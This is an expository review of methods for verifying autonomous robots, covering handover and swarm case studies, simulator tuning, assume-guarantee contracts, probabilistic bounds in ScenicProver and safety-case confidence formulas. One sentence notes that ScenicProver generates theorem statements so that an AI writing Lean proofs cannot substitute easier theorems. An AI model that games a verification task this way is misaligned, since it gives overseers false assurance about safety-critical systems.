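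The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a simulated person, and only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In the other 20, the leg fell out of the robot's hand. The grip never failed in the model, because nobody had thought of this when building it. The simulator's automatic check could also miss a dropped leg, because it started only once the sensors reported that the person was ready, and by then the leg could already be on the floor. The team noticed the problem by watching the simulation, and rewrote the check to start when the robot grasps the leg.

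They then had the real robot grasp and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the simulated rate of 20% was far too high. Ten volunteers then practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and each attempted ten handovers. Of the 100 attempts, 88 succeeded. In the other 12, the robot dropped the leg twice, missed a gentle pull seven times, and lost track of the leg's position three times.

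The simulated and real failures had mostly different causes. All 20 simulated failures were dropped legs, compared with 2 of the 12 real ones. The totals alone might have suggested rough agreement, since chance could explain the difference between 80 successes out of 100 in simulation and 88 out of 100 in reality.

### Making the answers agree

The team retuned the simulator to match the experiment. They replaced default values for the robot's weight, materials and joints with more realistic ones, and made the motion tracking lose the leg in 3.1% of readings. They also lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, by trial and error, so that the pressure sensor failed about as often as it had with the volunteers. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers succeeded.

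The model was harder to fix. When the team replaced the guessed sensor error rates with measured ones, the result stayed near 100%. The pressure sensor had failed in 7% of handovers, but the model applied this 7% to each reading and then let the robot try again. This resembles the mistake of treating camera errors as independent from frame to frame. The team changed the model so that each sensor takes one reading per handover, and then added the failures that it lacked:

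| Evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model, guessed sensor errors | 100.0% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Experiment with volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Retuned simulation | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Model, measured sensor errors per reading | 100.0% |
| Model, measured sensor errors per handover | 90.0% |
| Model, with dropped legs added | 88.2% |
| Model, with planning failures added | 88.0% |

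One can reproduce the last figure with a pocket calculator:

0.9286 × 0.9694 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The robot kept hold of the leg in 98 of 100 attempts. The pressure sensor worked in 91 of the 98 handovers that got as far as the sensors (0.9286), and the position tracking worked in 95 (0.9694). The motion-planning software worked in 499 of 500 simulations.

### How much the agreement is worth

The paper reports an average success rate of "87.9% ± 0.1%" from the three final figures. The ±0.1% describes how close the figures are to each other, not how close they are to the robot's true success rate. The team had tuned the simulator to the experiment's failure rates and entered the same rates into the model. Three of the four numbers that PRISM multiplied came from the experiment, so the result could hardly be far from 88%. If the volunteers had succeeded only 75 times, the same procedure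 would have produced three figures near 75%.

The success rates match partly by luck. The 12 real failures happened in 12 different handovers, but the model treats failures as independent, so two can occur in the same handover. This raises its success rate slightly, to 88.2%. The model also includes a planning failure that no volunteer saw, which brings the rate back to 88.0%. In the retuned simulator, the pressure sensor fails 6.5% of the time instead of 7.1%, and the position tracking fails 4.2% of the time instead of 3.1%, so the errors roughly cancel. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the matching totals make the simulator look more accurate than it is.

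The experiment alone gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 80% to 94%, roughly 70 times as wide as ±0.1%. The 500 simulations can't narrow it because they contain no new information about the real sensors. The paper concludes that the robot meets the 60% requirement and misses the 95% one, and both conclusions follow from the experiment alone.

The second conclusion is also less certain than the interval suggests, because the interval is valid only if the 100 handovers were independent. One volunteer had four of the 12 failures and four volunteers had none. The team found no significant effect of robotics experience or of practice during the trials, but some people may pull more gently than others. If we treat the ten volunteers as the sample, rather than the handovers, a rough 95% interval runs from 78% to 98% and includes the required 95%. Testing ten more volunteers would do more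 to establish whether the requirement is met than running 10,000 more simulations.

Independent confirmation would have required data that the team had not used for tuning. For example, they could have tuned the simulator on five volunteers and predicted the results of the other five. The paper contains one comparison of this kind, although it doesn't present it as such. The robot is supposed to start at restricted speed, and nobody tuned the simulator to match how often the robot breaks this rule. It did so in 63 of 500 simulations (13%) and in 20 of 98 recorded experiments (20%). Both methods found the fault, but the simulated rate was more than a third too low. Chance may explain part of the gap. This comparison is probably a better guide to the simulator's accuracy than the match between 87.8% and 88.0%.

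### A crash that no volunteer saw

The comparison was still worth making, because it exposed the forgotten grip failures and the misapplied sensor errors. The large number of simulations also revealed a fault that the experiment had missed. In one of the 500 runs, the motion-planning software did not respond in time. The control program had no code to handle this, so it crashed, and the robot never reached a decision about the handover.

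A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 experiments. The 500 simulations took less than ten hours of computing. The 0.2% rate is a rough estimate, because one crash in 500 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The timeout might never happen on the real robot, since running the simulator may have slowed the computer down, but the missing error handling is a defect either way.

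### Same words, different checks

The team also checked seven other requirements, this time without trying to make the methods agree. Four of them show how much can depend on the details of each check:

| Requirement | Model | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is ready, hand over the leg | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| If the person is not ready, do not hand it over | 100% | 53 of 53 | never arose |
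| Start at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never arose | 90 of 90 |

The simulator has a perfect score in the first row because its check defined "ready" as reported ready by the sensors, so a sensor error could not count as a violation. In the experiment, people judged from video and sensor records whether the volunteer was ready, so sensor errors did count.

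The rule against handing the leg to an unready person matters most for safety, since a robot that lets go too early may drop the leg on someone's foot. No method found a violation, but none of them really tested the rule:

- Every volunteer was ready every time.
- The simulated person was also ready in every run. The 53 cases appear to be those in which the sensors wrongly reported otherwise.
- In the model, the person is always ready too, and the chance that a sensor wrongly reports readiness is zero. The team chose zero because the experiments had produced no such errors, but with no unready volunteers there was no opportunity for one.

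The methods agree here because they share a gap. In the last row, the experiment covered a case that the simulation missed. The simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, but the volunteers often did, and the robot's hand always stayed below the limit of 250 millimetres per second.

If engineers run out of time before their methods agree, Webster and colleagues suggest using the lowest estimate. Estimates of 92%, 93% and 98% would then support a claim of at least 92%. This is reasonable if at least one of the estimates is cautious. If all three methods overlook the same kind of failure, even the lowest estimate is too high.

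### Robots in a cloakroom

Farrell and colleagues say that scaling the approach beyond narrow tasks, such as a single handover, is an open problem. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to a group of robots that fetch coats in a public cloakroom. Five robots wander at random through a room 3.7 metres square, look for carriers that hold the coats, and take them to a delivery area. They must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it. Each robot's program is simple, but whether the group blocks the exit depends on how the robots get in each other's way.

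The team ran 1,000 simulations without detailed physics and ten with it, each covering 200 seconds. They used the results to build PRISM models, then ran five trials with real robots. Every method showed robots entering the red zone. The paper reports no retuning after the physical trials, so this agreement is better evidence than the matching success rates in the handover study. But agreement was also easier to reach here, because a single entry breaks the rule.

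The methods did not agree on how long the robots stayed there:

| Average time in a 200-second run | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

An engineer who relied on the simulation would underestimate crowding near the exit by a factor of four. The physical figures are uncertain too, because there were only five trials and the tracking cameras sometimes lost a robot, for instance when it was underneath a carrier. Between 10% and 21% of the position data was missing, and one robot went untracked for almost 23 seconds. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small simulation errors that add up over a run. They considered it too expensive to run enough physical trials to find out more.

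The model checker added little independent evidence. In the model built from the detailed simulations, PRISM found a robot in the red zone in 46 of 200 one-second steps, which reproduces the simulation's 46 seconds. Building the models helped improve the design, however. The team discovered that the robots in the simpler simulation spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, and the verification engineers got the designers to add a missing step for dropping off carriers.

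### Testing a model on new data

Two studies from 2025 use real or new data to measure how far a model or simulator can be trusted, as an alternative to tuning one method until it matches another. Neither repeats the full three-way comparison.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses separate data for building a model and testing it. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, Peper and Miao's team use one set of recorded runs to build an interval Markov model of perception errors, and calculate the model's worst-case safety probability. They then collect runs in the environment where the system will operate, and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall within the model's ranges.

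In the handover study, the pressure sensor's 7 failures in 98 handovers would give a range of about 3% to 14%. Suppose the robot moves to a factory where people wear thick gloves, and the sensor fails in 20 of 98 handovers. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the factory's true rate lies within that range is below 5%. The engineers would then know that the model's 88% doesn't apply there. With a tuned model, they would probably have adjusted the sensor's failure rate again and reported a new match.

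A model with very wide ranges passes this test easily, but its worst-case safety probability is too low to be useful. Peper and colleagues' method shows this trade-off. Their theorem also requires the error rates to fit in every state of the system, but in practice they recommend using the median across states because some states have too little data. The median can be good even when the model is badly wrong in a few states, and those may be the dangerous ones. They tested the method on an artificial example and a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, but not on a physical robot.

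Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, leave the simulator's errors in place and measure them. They repeat each real trial in the simulator under the same conditions, and run many further simulations without a real counterpart. The estimate is then:

real success rate ≈ average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

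Suppose 80% of 1,000 simulated handovers succeed. In 60 paired trials, the real robot succeeds 53 times and the simulated one 48 times. Adding the difference, 5/60 or 8.3 percentage points, to the 80% gives an estimated success rate of 88.3% for the real robot.

The precision of this estimate depends on whether the real and simulated robots fail in the same trials. If all 7 real failures are among the 12 simulated ones, the standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, slightly below the 4.1 points from the 60 real trials alone. If the failures never coincide, the standard error is about 7.3 points, and the engineers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

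Badithela and colleagues tried this with a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen objects, using 60 paired trials at a time. For one control program, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the simulations replaced more than 25% of the real trials that the same precision would otherwise have required. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the simulations replaced just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations replaced no real trials. These reductions are modest, but the method gives a valid confidence interval even when the simulator is poor. That guarantee requires all the objects to come from the same source, but in the experiments the extra simulated objects came from a different collection, which the team had filtered to resemble the real ones.

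The retuned handover simulator would probably be useless for this purpose, despite its matching success rate. Simulated losses of leg tracking and the strength of each pull are random, so the simulator can't predict which real handovers will fail. It might become useful if the team measured how hard each volunteer pulled and gave the simulated person the same pull. They couldn't do this at the time because their recordings didn't contain enough information about the forces.

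## Dividing a safety claim among components

In the handover study, engineers checked one requirement with several methods. Engineers can also split a requirement into a contract for each component and check each contract with the method that suits it. For the braking car, they might test the perception software on recorded drives, prove a theorem about the controller and measure the brakes on a track. *IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) sorts a robot's requirements in advance by whether engineers can check them by analysis or only by experiment. Engineers still have to show that the contracts together imply the claim about the whole system.

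### Contracts for the braking car

A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*) of an assumption and a guarantee. A component satisfies it if *G* holds whenever *A* does, written *A* ⇒ *G*. For the car, let *r* be the distance to a stopped vehicle when the controller receives the report, *b* the distance when the brakes start to slow the car, and *s* the distance left once the car has stopped.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
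|---|---|---|
| Perception | clear air | *r* ≥ 60 m |
| Control | a report arrives, speed up to 62 mph | *b* ≥ *r* − 8.4 m |
| Brakes | full braking command, dry road, speed up to 62 mph | *s* ≥ *b* − 48.4 m |

The stopping formula gives 8.4 and 48.4 metres, rounded up, for a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared.

Composition derives a contract for the components working together. Perception provides the report that the controller assumes, and the controller provides the command that the brakes assume, so both of these assumptions drop out. Clear air, a dry road and the speed limit remain, because no component guarantees them. The guarantees combine into

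*s* ≥ *b* − 48.4 ≥ *r* − 56.8 ≥ 3.2 metres

Refinement decides whether one contract is strong enough to stand in for another. The contract (*A*, *G*) refines (*A*′, *G*′) if

*A*′ ⇒ *A*  and  (*A* ⇒ *G*) ⇒ (*A*′ ⇒ *G*′)

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and promises at least as much. Suppose the system claim is that on a dry highway, in clear daylight and at up to 62 mph, the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle (*s* > 0). The composed contract refines this claim because the claim already assumes everything the contract needs, and 3.2 is more than zero. If the claim also covered wet roads, the contract would no longer refine it, and the engineers would need a weaker assumption about the brakes.

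Writing the contracts this way also exposes the late report described in the first section. If the perception contract guaranteed only that perception produces a report at 60 metres, the derivation could not be completed, because nothing would connect that guarantee to *r*, the distance at which the controller receives the report. This works only if somebody thinks to define *r* as the distance on arrival.

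*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name that does this algebra automatically for contracts made of linear inequalities, like those in the table. The tool eliminates internal variables such as *r* and *b*, so the result contains only the system's inputs and outputs. It can also calculate a quotient, which is the contract for a missing component. Given the controller, the brakes and the claim, the quotient would require perception to achieve *r* > 56.8 metres. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) applies Pacti to early design, when engineers may not yet have specified every subsystem.

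Linear inequalities are restrictive because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The table avoids this problem by fixing the top speed. Pacti also does not compose two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's output, because the reasoning could be circular.

### Rovers checked piece by piece

An earlier study divided the work among several formal tools but did not put the results back together. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, took a simulation of NASA's Mars rover and added a program that makes its decisions. The real rover gets most of its decisions from Earth, and a message takes 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. The simulated one patrols a few waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and should not open its arm or mast in strong wind. The team checked it in four ways:

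- A model checker explored the decision program itself. It established, for example, that after setting off for a waypoint the rover eventually believes that it has arrived.
- The program verifier Dafny proved properties of how the rover responds to its surroundings, such as that it selects no action until its wheels, arm and mast are ready.
- Another model checker examined the messages between the software and the hardware controllers. It confirmed that every command eventually gets a result.
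- Monitors checked during the simulation that the readings matched what the Dafny model had assumed.

Each tool suits its part, and the model checker for the decision program could not have handled the messages. But the results together do not support a claim about the whole rover. The decision program may record that the rover has reached a waypoint when it is somewhere else, and no contract connects this record to the accuracy of the position estimate. Cardoso and colleagues left the task of linking the results for future work.

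Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues (2020) gave a rule for components connected in a chain in *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems*. If each component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, then whenever the first component's assumption holds, the last component's guarantee eventually holds. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022) extended the rule to branches and loops in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, and applied it to a simulated rover that inspects 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They reviewed the localisation code by eye, tested navigation in simulation, model-checked the decision program and proved the radiation classifier correct by hand.

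The rule is sound, but "eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that brakes only after a crash would satisfy it. The evidence for the individual contracts is also uneven. The navigation contract requires the rover to reach the position it was sent to. In 47 simulated runs it stopped an average of 21 centimetres away, which Luckcuck and colleagues accepted because it was within their tolerance of 25 centimetres. The worst run ended 43 centimetres away, which is too far even if the tolerance applies to each coordinate separately. If that was the only failure, the runs support a success rate of at least 90% at a 95% confidence level. The rule cannot include a success rate and treats the contract as true.

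Translating a contract into a tool's language can also weaken it. The waste-store contract requires the rover to inspect each waypoint it reaches. In the model checker's language, the "inspect" action did not record which waypoint the rover was inspecting, so a program could have skipped the inspection at waypoint 4 and still passed once it inspected waypoint 5. The team noticed this and checked a stricter version.

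Sometimes a component needs a different method because the first one takes too long. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues studied a rover that plans routes across a grid. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the model checker could not verify the planner on grids larger than 4 × 4. The team switched to a proof that covers grids of any size, but had to simplify the planner first.

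System tests can catch errors that the contracts don't cover. The driverless freight train that Eder and colleagues describe combines four estimates of its position, weighted by reliability. A module-level proof can show that the software calculates the weighted average correctly, but not that the average is close to the train's true position when the wheels slip. Tests of the whole train can reveal such errors. The team reuses the module models to measure how much of the modules' behaviour the tests exercise, which helps to decide when to stop testing.

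### Turning evidence into probabilities

Tests fit awkwardly into a logic of contracts. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether there is a sound way to extend testing from ordinary properties to contracts. One difficulty is that any run in which the assumption is false satisfies the contract trivially. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, offer a practical answer. Their tool, first posted in November 2025, gives each contract a lower bound *p* on the probability that a run satisfies it, together with a confidence level *c* for that bound. The numbers can come from three kinds of evidence:

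- **Proof.** The user supplies a proof in the language Lean. If Lean's checker accepts it, *p* and *c* are both 1. For now, this works only for components whose code consists of fairly simple arithmetic without loops.
- **Test.** The tool draws random scenes from a program that describes the traffic and weather, simulates them and counts how many runs satisfy the contract. It then calculates a one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.
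- **Assumption.** The user enters *p* and *c*, perhaps from a manufacturer's specification. The tool does not check them.

When one contract refines another, the weaker contract inherits *p* and *c* unchanged. Composition costs something. A system can violate its composed contract only if at least one component violates its own, and the probability of that is at most (1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂). The bound for the system is therefore

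*p* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1  at confidence level  *c* = *c*₁ × *c*₂

The confidence levels multiply because both component bounds have to be correct, and the tool assumes that they go wrong independently.

The tool's emergency-braking example provides real numbers. The claim is that the car always stays more than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, provided that it starts from a standstill outside a buffer distance and that the other vehicle never slows faster than the car itself can. The perception contract requires distances accurate to 0.1 metres. In eight hours of simulation, 3,374 of 3,594 valid runs met it, which gives a bound of 92.55% at a 99.9% confidence level. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes slow the car as specified in at least 99% of runs, also at 99.9%. They proved the controller's contract, so it costs nothing. The result is

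*p* = 0.9255 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.9155
*c* = 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.998

They present this 91.55% as what testing the system as a single block would achieve. That is slightly misleading, because the figure already relies on a proof about the controller and an assumption about the brakes.

### Proving one region and testing the rest

Engineers can also divide a claim by conditions. Vin and colleagues introduce an operation called weak merge for this. It joins a contract for one set of conditions to a contract for the others, and promises that at least one of the two guarantees holds. This is most useful when both contracts make the same guarantee. If a share *q* of scenes falls in the first set, the bound is

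*p* = *p*₁*q* + *p*₂(1 − *q*)

In the braking example, the car has a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three distances they measure. Under the assumed specifications, the radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. The team proved this in Lean.

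These conditions cover 35% of scenes. ScenicProver counts each of those scenes as a pass without simulating it, and uses the eight hours to simulate the other 65%. The conditions that apply must be known at the start of a run, which is easy if the weather is fixed for the whole run but impossible if rain might begin halfway through.

The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the ground, and move closer whenever it is too far away. It combines satellite positioning with a system that estimates motion from camera images and other sensors. The assumed specifications limit the error of both to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the horizontal wind is at most 6 metres per second. Another assumption limits how far the wind can push the drone off its commanded path. Together, these conditions cover 53% of scenes.

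| After 8 hours of simulation | Emergency braking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes covered by proof | 35% | 53% |
| Failures when testing all scenes | 220 of 3,594 | 0 of 1,752 |
| Failures when testing only the rest | 197 of 3,643 | 0 of 1,738 |
| Bound from testing all scenes | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound from proof and testing | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence level | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The failure counts for emergency braking refer to the perception contract, and those for the drone to the whole system.

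The drone's improvement is easy to reproduce. With no failures in 1,738 runs, the failure rate in scenes outside the proved conditions is at most 0.40%. Those scenes make up 47% of the total, so they contribute at most 0.19 percentage points (47% of 0.40%) to the overall failure rate.

The team wrote the proofs for the braking example by hand, which took significant time, while Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone example in a few minutes. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, so an AI writing the proofs can't substitute easier theorems.

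### A discrepancy in the braking result

The published run counts cast doubt on the 94.59%. That figure is a 95.59% bound for perception minus one percentage point for assumed brake failures. But when the team tested perception in all conditions, only 93.88% of runs met the same requirement. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a 99.9% confidence interval around that result has an upper limit of about 95.1%, which is still below the bound.

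The failure counts conflict in the same way. The combined analysis sampled 5,519 valid scenes, counted 1,876 as passes because of the proof, and found 197 failures among the rest, for an overall failure rate of 3.6%. At that rate, the 3,594 runs in all conditions should have produced about 128 failures, but they produced 220. The excess suggests that perception also failed in some of the scenes that the proof covers.

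The proof is probably correct. The simulated radar or laser may have violated the specification assumed for it, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some way that the counts don't show. Until someone finds the cause, 91.55% is the safer figure to use. The drone results don't conflict, since neither set of runs had any failures.

### How much rests on assumptions

The 94.59% bound allows a failure rate of up to 5.41%. Of this, 4.41 percentage points come from the perception tests and 1 point from the assumed brake performance. The sensor specifications contribute nothing because the tool treats them as certain. It also treats the speedometer as perfect.

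If the radar or laser violates its specification in one in 20 of the scenes covered by the proof, and perception fails each time, the bound drops by 5% of 35%, or 1.75 points, to 92.84%. If this happens in about one in 11 of those scenes, the advantage over testing all scenes disappears.

The drone's advantage is more fragile because its bound is much tighter. Failures in about one in 265 of the scenes covered by the proof would cancel the gain from 99.61% to 99.81%. Of the 1,752 runs in all conditions, roughly 930 must have fallen within the proved conditions, and none of those failed. That is some reassurance, but at a 99.9% confidence level it only shows that the failure rate in those conditions is below 0.74%, about twice the rate that would cancel the gain.

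The bound *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 holds even if the components' failures are related, as when rain both disturbs the radar and weakens the brakes. ScenicProver needs independence only to multiply confidence levels. Without it, the combined level could be as low as *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 1, which for two levels of 99.9% is still 99.8%. The difference becomes serious only with many components at low confidence levels. Ten components at 95%, for example, give 60% with independence and possibly only 50% without it.

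A shared mistake is more dangerous. If the simulator represents rain wrongly, every test involving rain may be wrong in the same direction, and neither formula allows for this. Vin and colleagues state that their bounds are sound for the simulated system and leave the simulation-to-reality gap to future work. That gap could be large here. The simulated sensors add artificial errors to the true distance, and the camera, which stands in for a machine-learning system, adds only a little random noise, whereas a real network's errors can persist for many frames. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, about 7% of the runs that had been safe in simulation were unsafe, and an error of that size would outweigh every improvement in the table.

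An assessor who doubts the sensor specifications may have much less than 99.8% confidence in the claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that proofs, statistics and simulation results differ too much in strength for a single confidence score. ScenicProver partly meets this objection by printing the whole argument as a tree, with each piece of evidence marked as proved, tested or assumed, but the percentage at the top doesn't show these differences.

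### More components, weaker bounds

Each component whose contract is less than certain takes something away from the system's bound. If every component has a bound of 99% at a 99.9% confidence level, the totals fall as follows:

| Components | Bound for the system | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 90.5% |

A system with a bound of 0% can still work in some runs. If the components failed independently, all 100 would work in 37% of runs, and if they tended to fail together, the figure could be much higher. The bound is 0% because it has to hold even in the worst case, in which no two failures ever coincide.

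Testing many components separately therefore takes far more runs than testing the whole system. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires 2,995 runs of the whole system. If engineers instead test ten components separately, they must show that each fails in fewer than one run in 10,000, with about 99.5% confidence. This takes roughly 52,800 runs per component, or 528,000 in total, which is about 176 times as many. Component tests often cost less per run than system tests, but rarely by enough to offset this difference.

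Proved components don't weaken the overall bound, because their own bound is 100%. It therefore makes sense to separate the components that engineers can prove, such as a braking controller or a median filter, and to test the rest in as few blocks as possible. Dividing the claim by conditions also weakens it little, because weak merge averages the bounds instead of adding up the failures.

Separate contracts also reduce the work of re-verifying a system when its software changes. In the waste-store study, Luckcuck and colleagues designed a replacement for the rover's decision program and verified it in Dafny against the same contract, so they could leave the other components' contracts unchanged. Similarly, a manufacturer that retrains a car's camera network would have to repeat the perception tests but could keep the controller's proof and the brake measurements.

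## Building one safety argument and estimating confidence in it

ScenicProver's bounds for automatic braking depend on assumptions about sensors and simulators. A safety case sets out such assumptions next to the evidence, so someone who didn't build the car can check how the conclusion follows. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the idea to Britain. In the 1970s, a government committee there found that fixed lists of safety measures encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Britain instead required companies to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. The practice later spread to oil rigs, railways, defence and cars.

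### Claims, evidence and conditions

A safety case divides its top claim into subclaims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Every step also depends on conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call sideclaims. For the braking car, the previous section's claim that the car stops before it reaches a stationary vehicle can serve as the top claim, and the contracts supply the subclaims:

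| Subclaim | Evidence | Sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| The controller receives a report at least 60 m from the vehicle | Tests on recorded drives | The recordings represent the highways where people will drive |
| The car travels at most 8.4 m before the brakes take effect | Proof about the controller, static analysis of its code, measured delays | The code follows the proved model, and delays on the road are no longer than the measured ones |
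| The car then stops within 48.4 m | Braking runs on a track | Customers' tyres and brakes are as good as the test car's |

The step from these subclaims to the top claim has its own sideclaim, that the distances add up and nothing else can stop the car from braking. The addition is easy to check, but ruling out other problems is much harder because someone has to think of everything that could interfere.

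Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what a test measured from what the measurement means. The test measured that the software reported the vehicle in time in all 3,000 recordings. The more useful claim, that the software reports vehicles in time on highways, also needs an argument about the recordings. In their own example, engineers measure how much of a program their tests exercise and conclude that it contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging routines. This conclusion follows only if they measured the compiled program rather than the source code.

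Reviewers then look for reasons a claim might be false. The developers must answer each one or show that the remaining risk is negligible. The number of remaining doubts matters, since ten static analysis warnings that people have reviewed and dismissed might be acceptable when 100 would not be.

### Tools that keep the argument up to date

A safety case can become outdated whenever the system's software changes. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that connects a safety case to the tools that produce its evidence. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, and the program translates it into a formal property. The program then uses a model checker (FDR or PRISM) or a theorem prover (Isabelle), whichever is suitable, to check the property against a model of the robot's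 software, and inserts the result into the safety case. The safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a common type of diagram with separate shapes for claims, reasoning steps, evidence, context, assumptions and justifications.

One of their examples is a robot that searches for dangerous gas and must record an obstacle's location within one time unit of detecting it. In the restricted English, this requirement becomes a rule that an "odometer" event must follow an "obstacle" event within one time unit. But an odometer measures the distance travelled, which doesn't give the location of a robot that has been wandering at random. A successful check would therefore support a weaker claim than the original requirement. Writing requirements in the restricted form is the only step that engineers still do by hand, so it deserves careful review.

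Abeywickrama and colleagues use a similar tool for the nuclear inspection robot they studied. It rebuilds parts of the GSN argument whenever the PRISM properties or results change, while engineers link the FDR results by hand. The team also proposes setting a minimum confidence, such as 95%, for individual claims and reopening a claim if evidence from operation lowers confidence below that minimum. So far they have implemented only the design stage of this plan.

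Both tools can keep evidence current, but a person still has to judge the sideclaims. For example, if a manufacturer fits cheaper tyres, every proof about the controller will still succeed when the tool reruns it.

### What standards ask for

The main attempt at general guidance for autonomous systems, P2817 from the engineering organisation IEEE, is still a draft. It helps users design a verification process that suits their needs and resources, and covers specifications, verification of components and whole systems, monitoring during operation, and evidence for certification. In their overview, *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, Arab, Ferraro and colleagues also explain why full verification is hard to achieve. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues reported in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (June 2026) that the draft was nearing completion after six years. IEEE still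 listed it as an active project at the end of August. IEEE's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) proposed extending the project's authorisation to December 31, 2026, so the group may soon need another extension.

The evidence that aviation and vehicle standards require depends on how dangerous a failure would be. DO-178C, for software in commercial aircraft, has five levels. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers of the most critical software must meet 71 objectives, including that every low-level requirement can be verified. ISO 26262, for cars, has four levels. Yan and colleagues name it among the standards that commonly require a safety case. A catalogue entry for a draft on AI testing from ISO (2025) lists it among the standards that recommend formal verification.

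The British defence standard 00-55 suggested supporting a safety claim with two separate arguments, one from proof and the other from statistical testing. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant also used a two-part argument for the software in its protection system. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) describe both in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* and point out that no theory established how much confidence a second argument adds.

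### When either piece of evidence would be enough

Bloomfield and Rushby propose simple formulas for estimating confidence in a safety argument. They apply the formulas only after reviewers have accepted the argument as logically sound. Doubt is 100% minus the assessor's confidence, so 95% confidence leaves 5% doubt.

For a single line of evidence, the assessor multiplies the confidence levels for the subclaim, the inference drawn from it and the sideclaim. If these are 80%, 95% and 90%, confidence in the conclusion is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 68.4%.

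Now suppose that two methods support the same claim. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the doubts are independent, they multiply:

doubt = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Adding static analysis to testing raises confidence from 95% to 99.5%, but this step depends on the sideclaim that the two methods are independent and together adequate. If the assessor is only 90% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 0.995 by 0.9 and get about 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. By this calculation, static analysis helps only if confidence in the sideclaim exceeds 95.5%.

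Multiplying by 90% gives the argument no credit when the sideclaim is false, so the lower figure doesn't show that the static analysis did harm. If the sideclaim is false only because the two methods share a blind spot, the tests still provide their 95%, and the total is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99.05%. The lower figure makes more sense if the tests and the analysis might both be inadequate, for example because both were done on the wrong version of the program.

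When nobody knows how the doubts are related, the Fréchet bounds give the possible range. For two pieces of evidence with confidence *c*₁ and *c*₂, either of which would be enough, the combined confidence lies between

max(*c*₁, *c*₂)  and  min(1, *c*₁ + *c*₂)

Two items of evidence at 49% each can therefore give a combined confidence anywhere from 49%, if they rule out exactly the same problems, to 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones. If they are independent, it is 74%. For the 95% and 90% above, the range is 95% to 100%, so a wrong assumption about dependence can change the result less when the evidence is strong.

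### When the subclaims cover different things

Subclaims often deal with separate situations. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. They take a weighted sum:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

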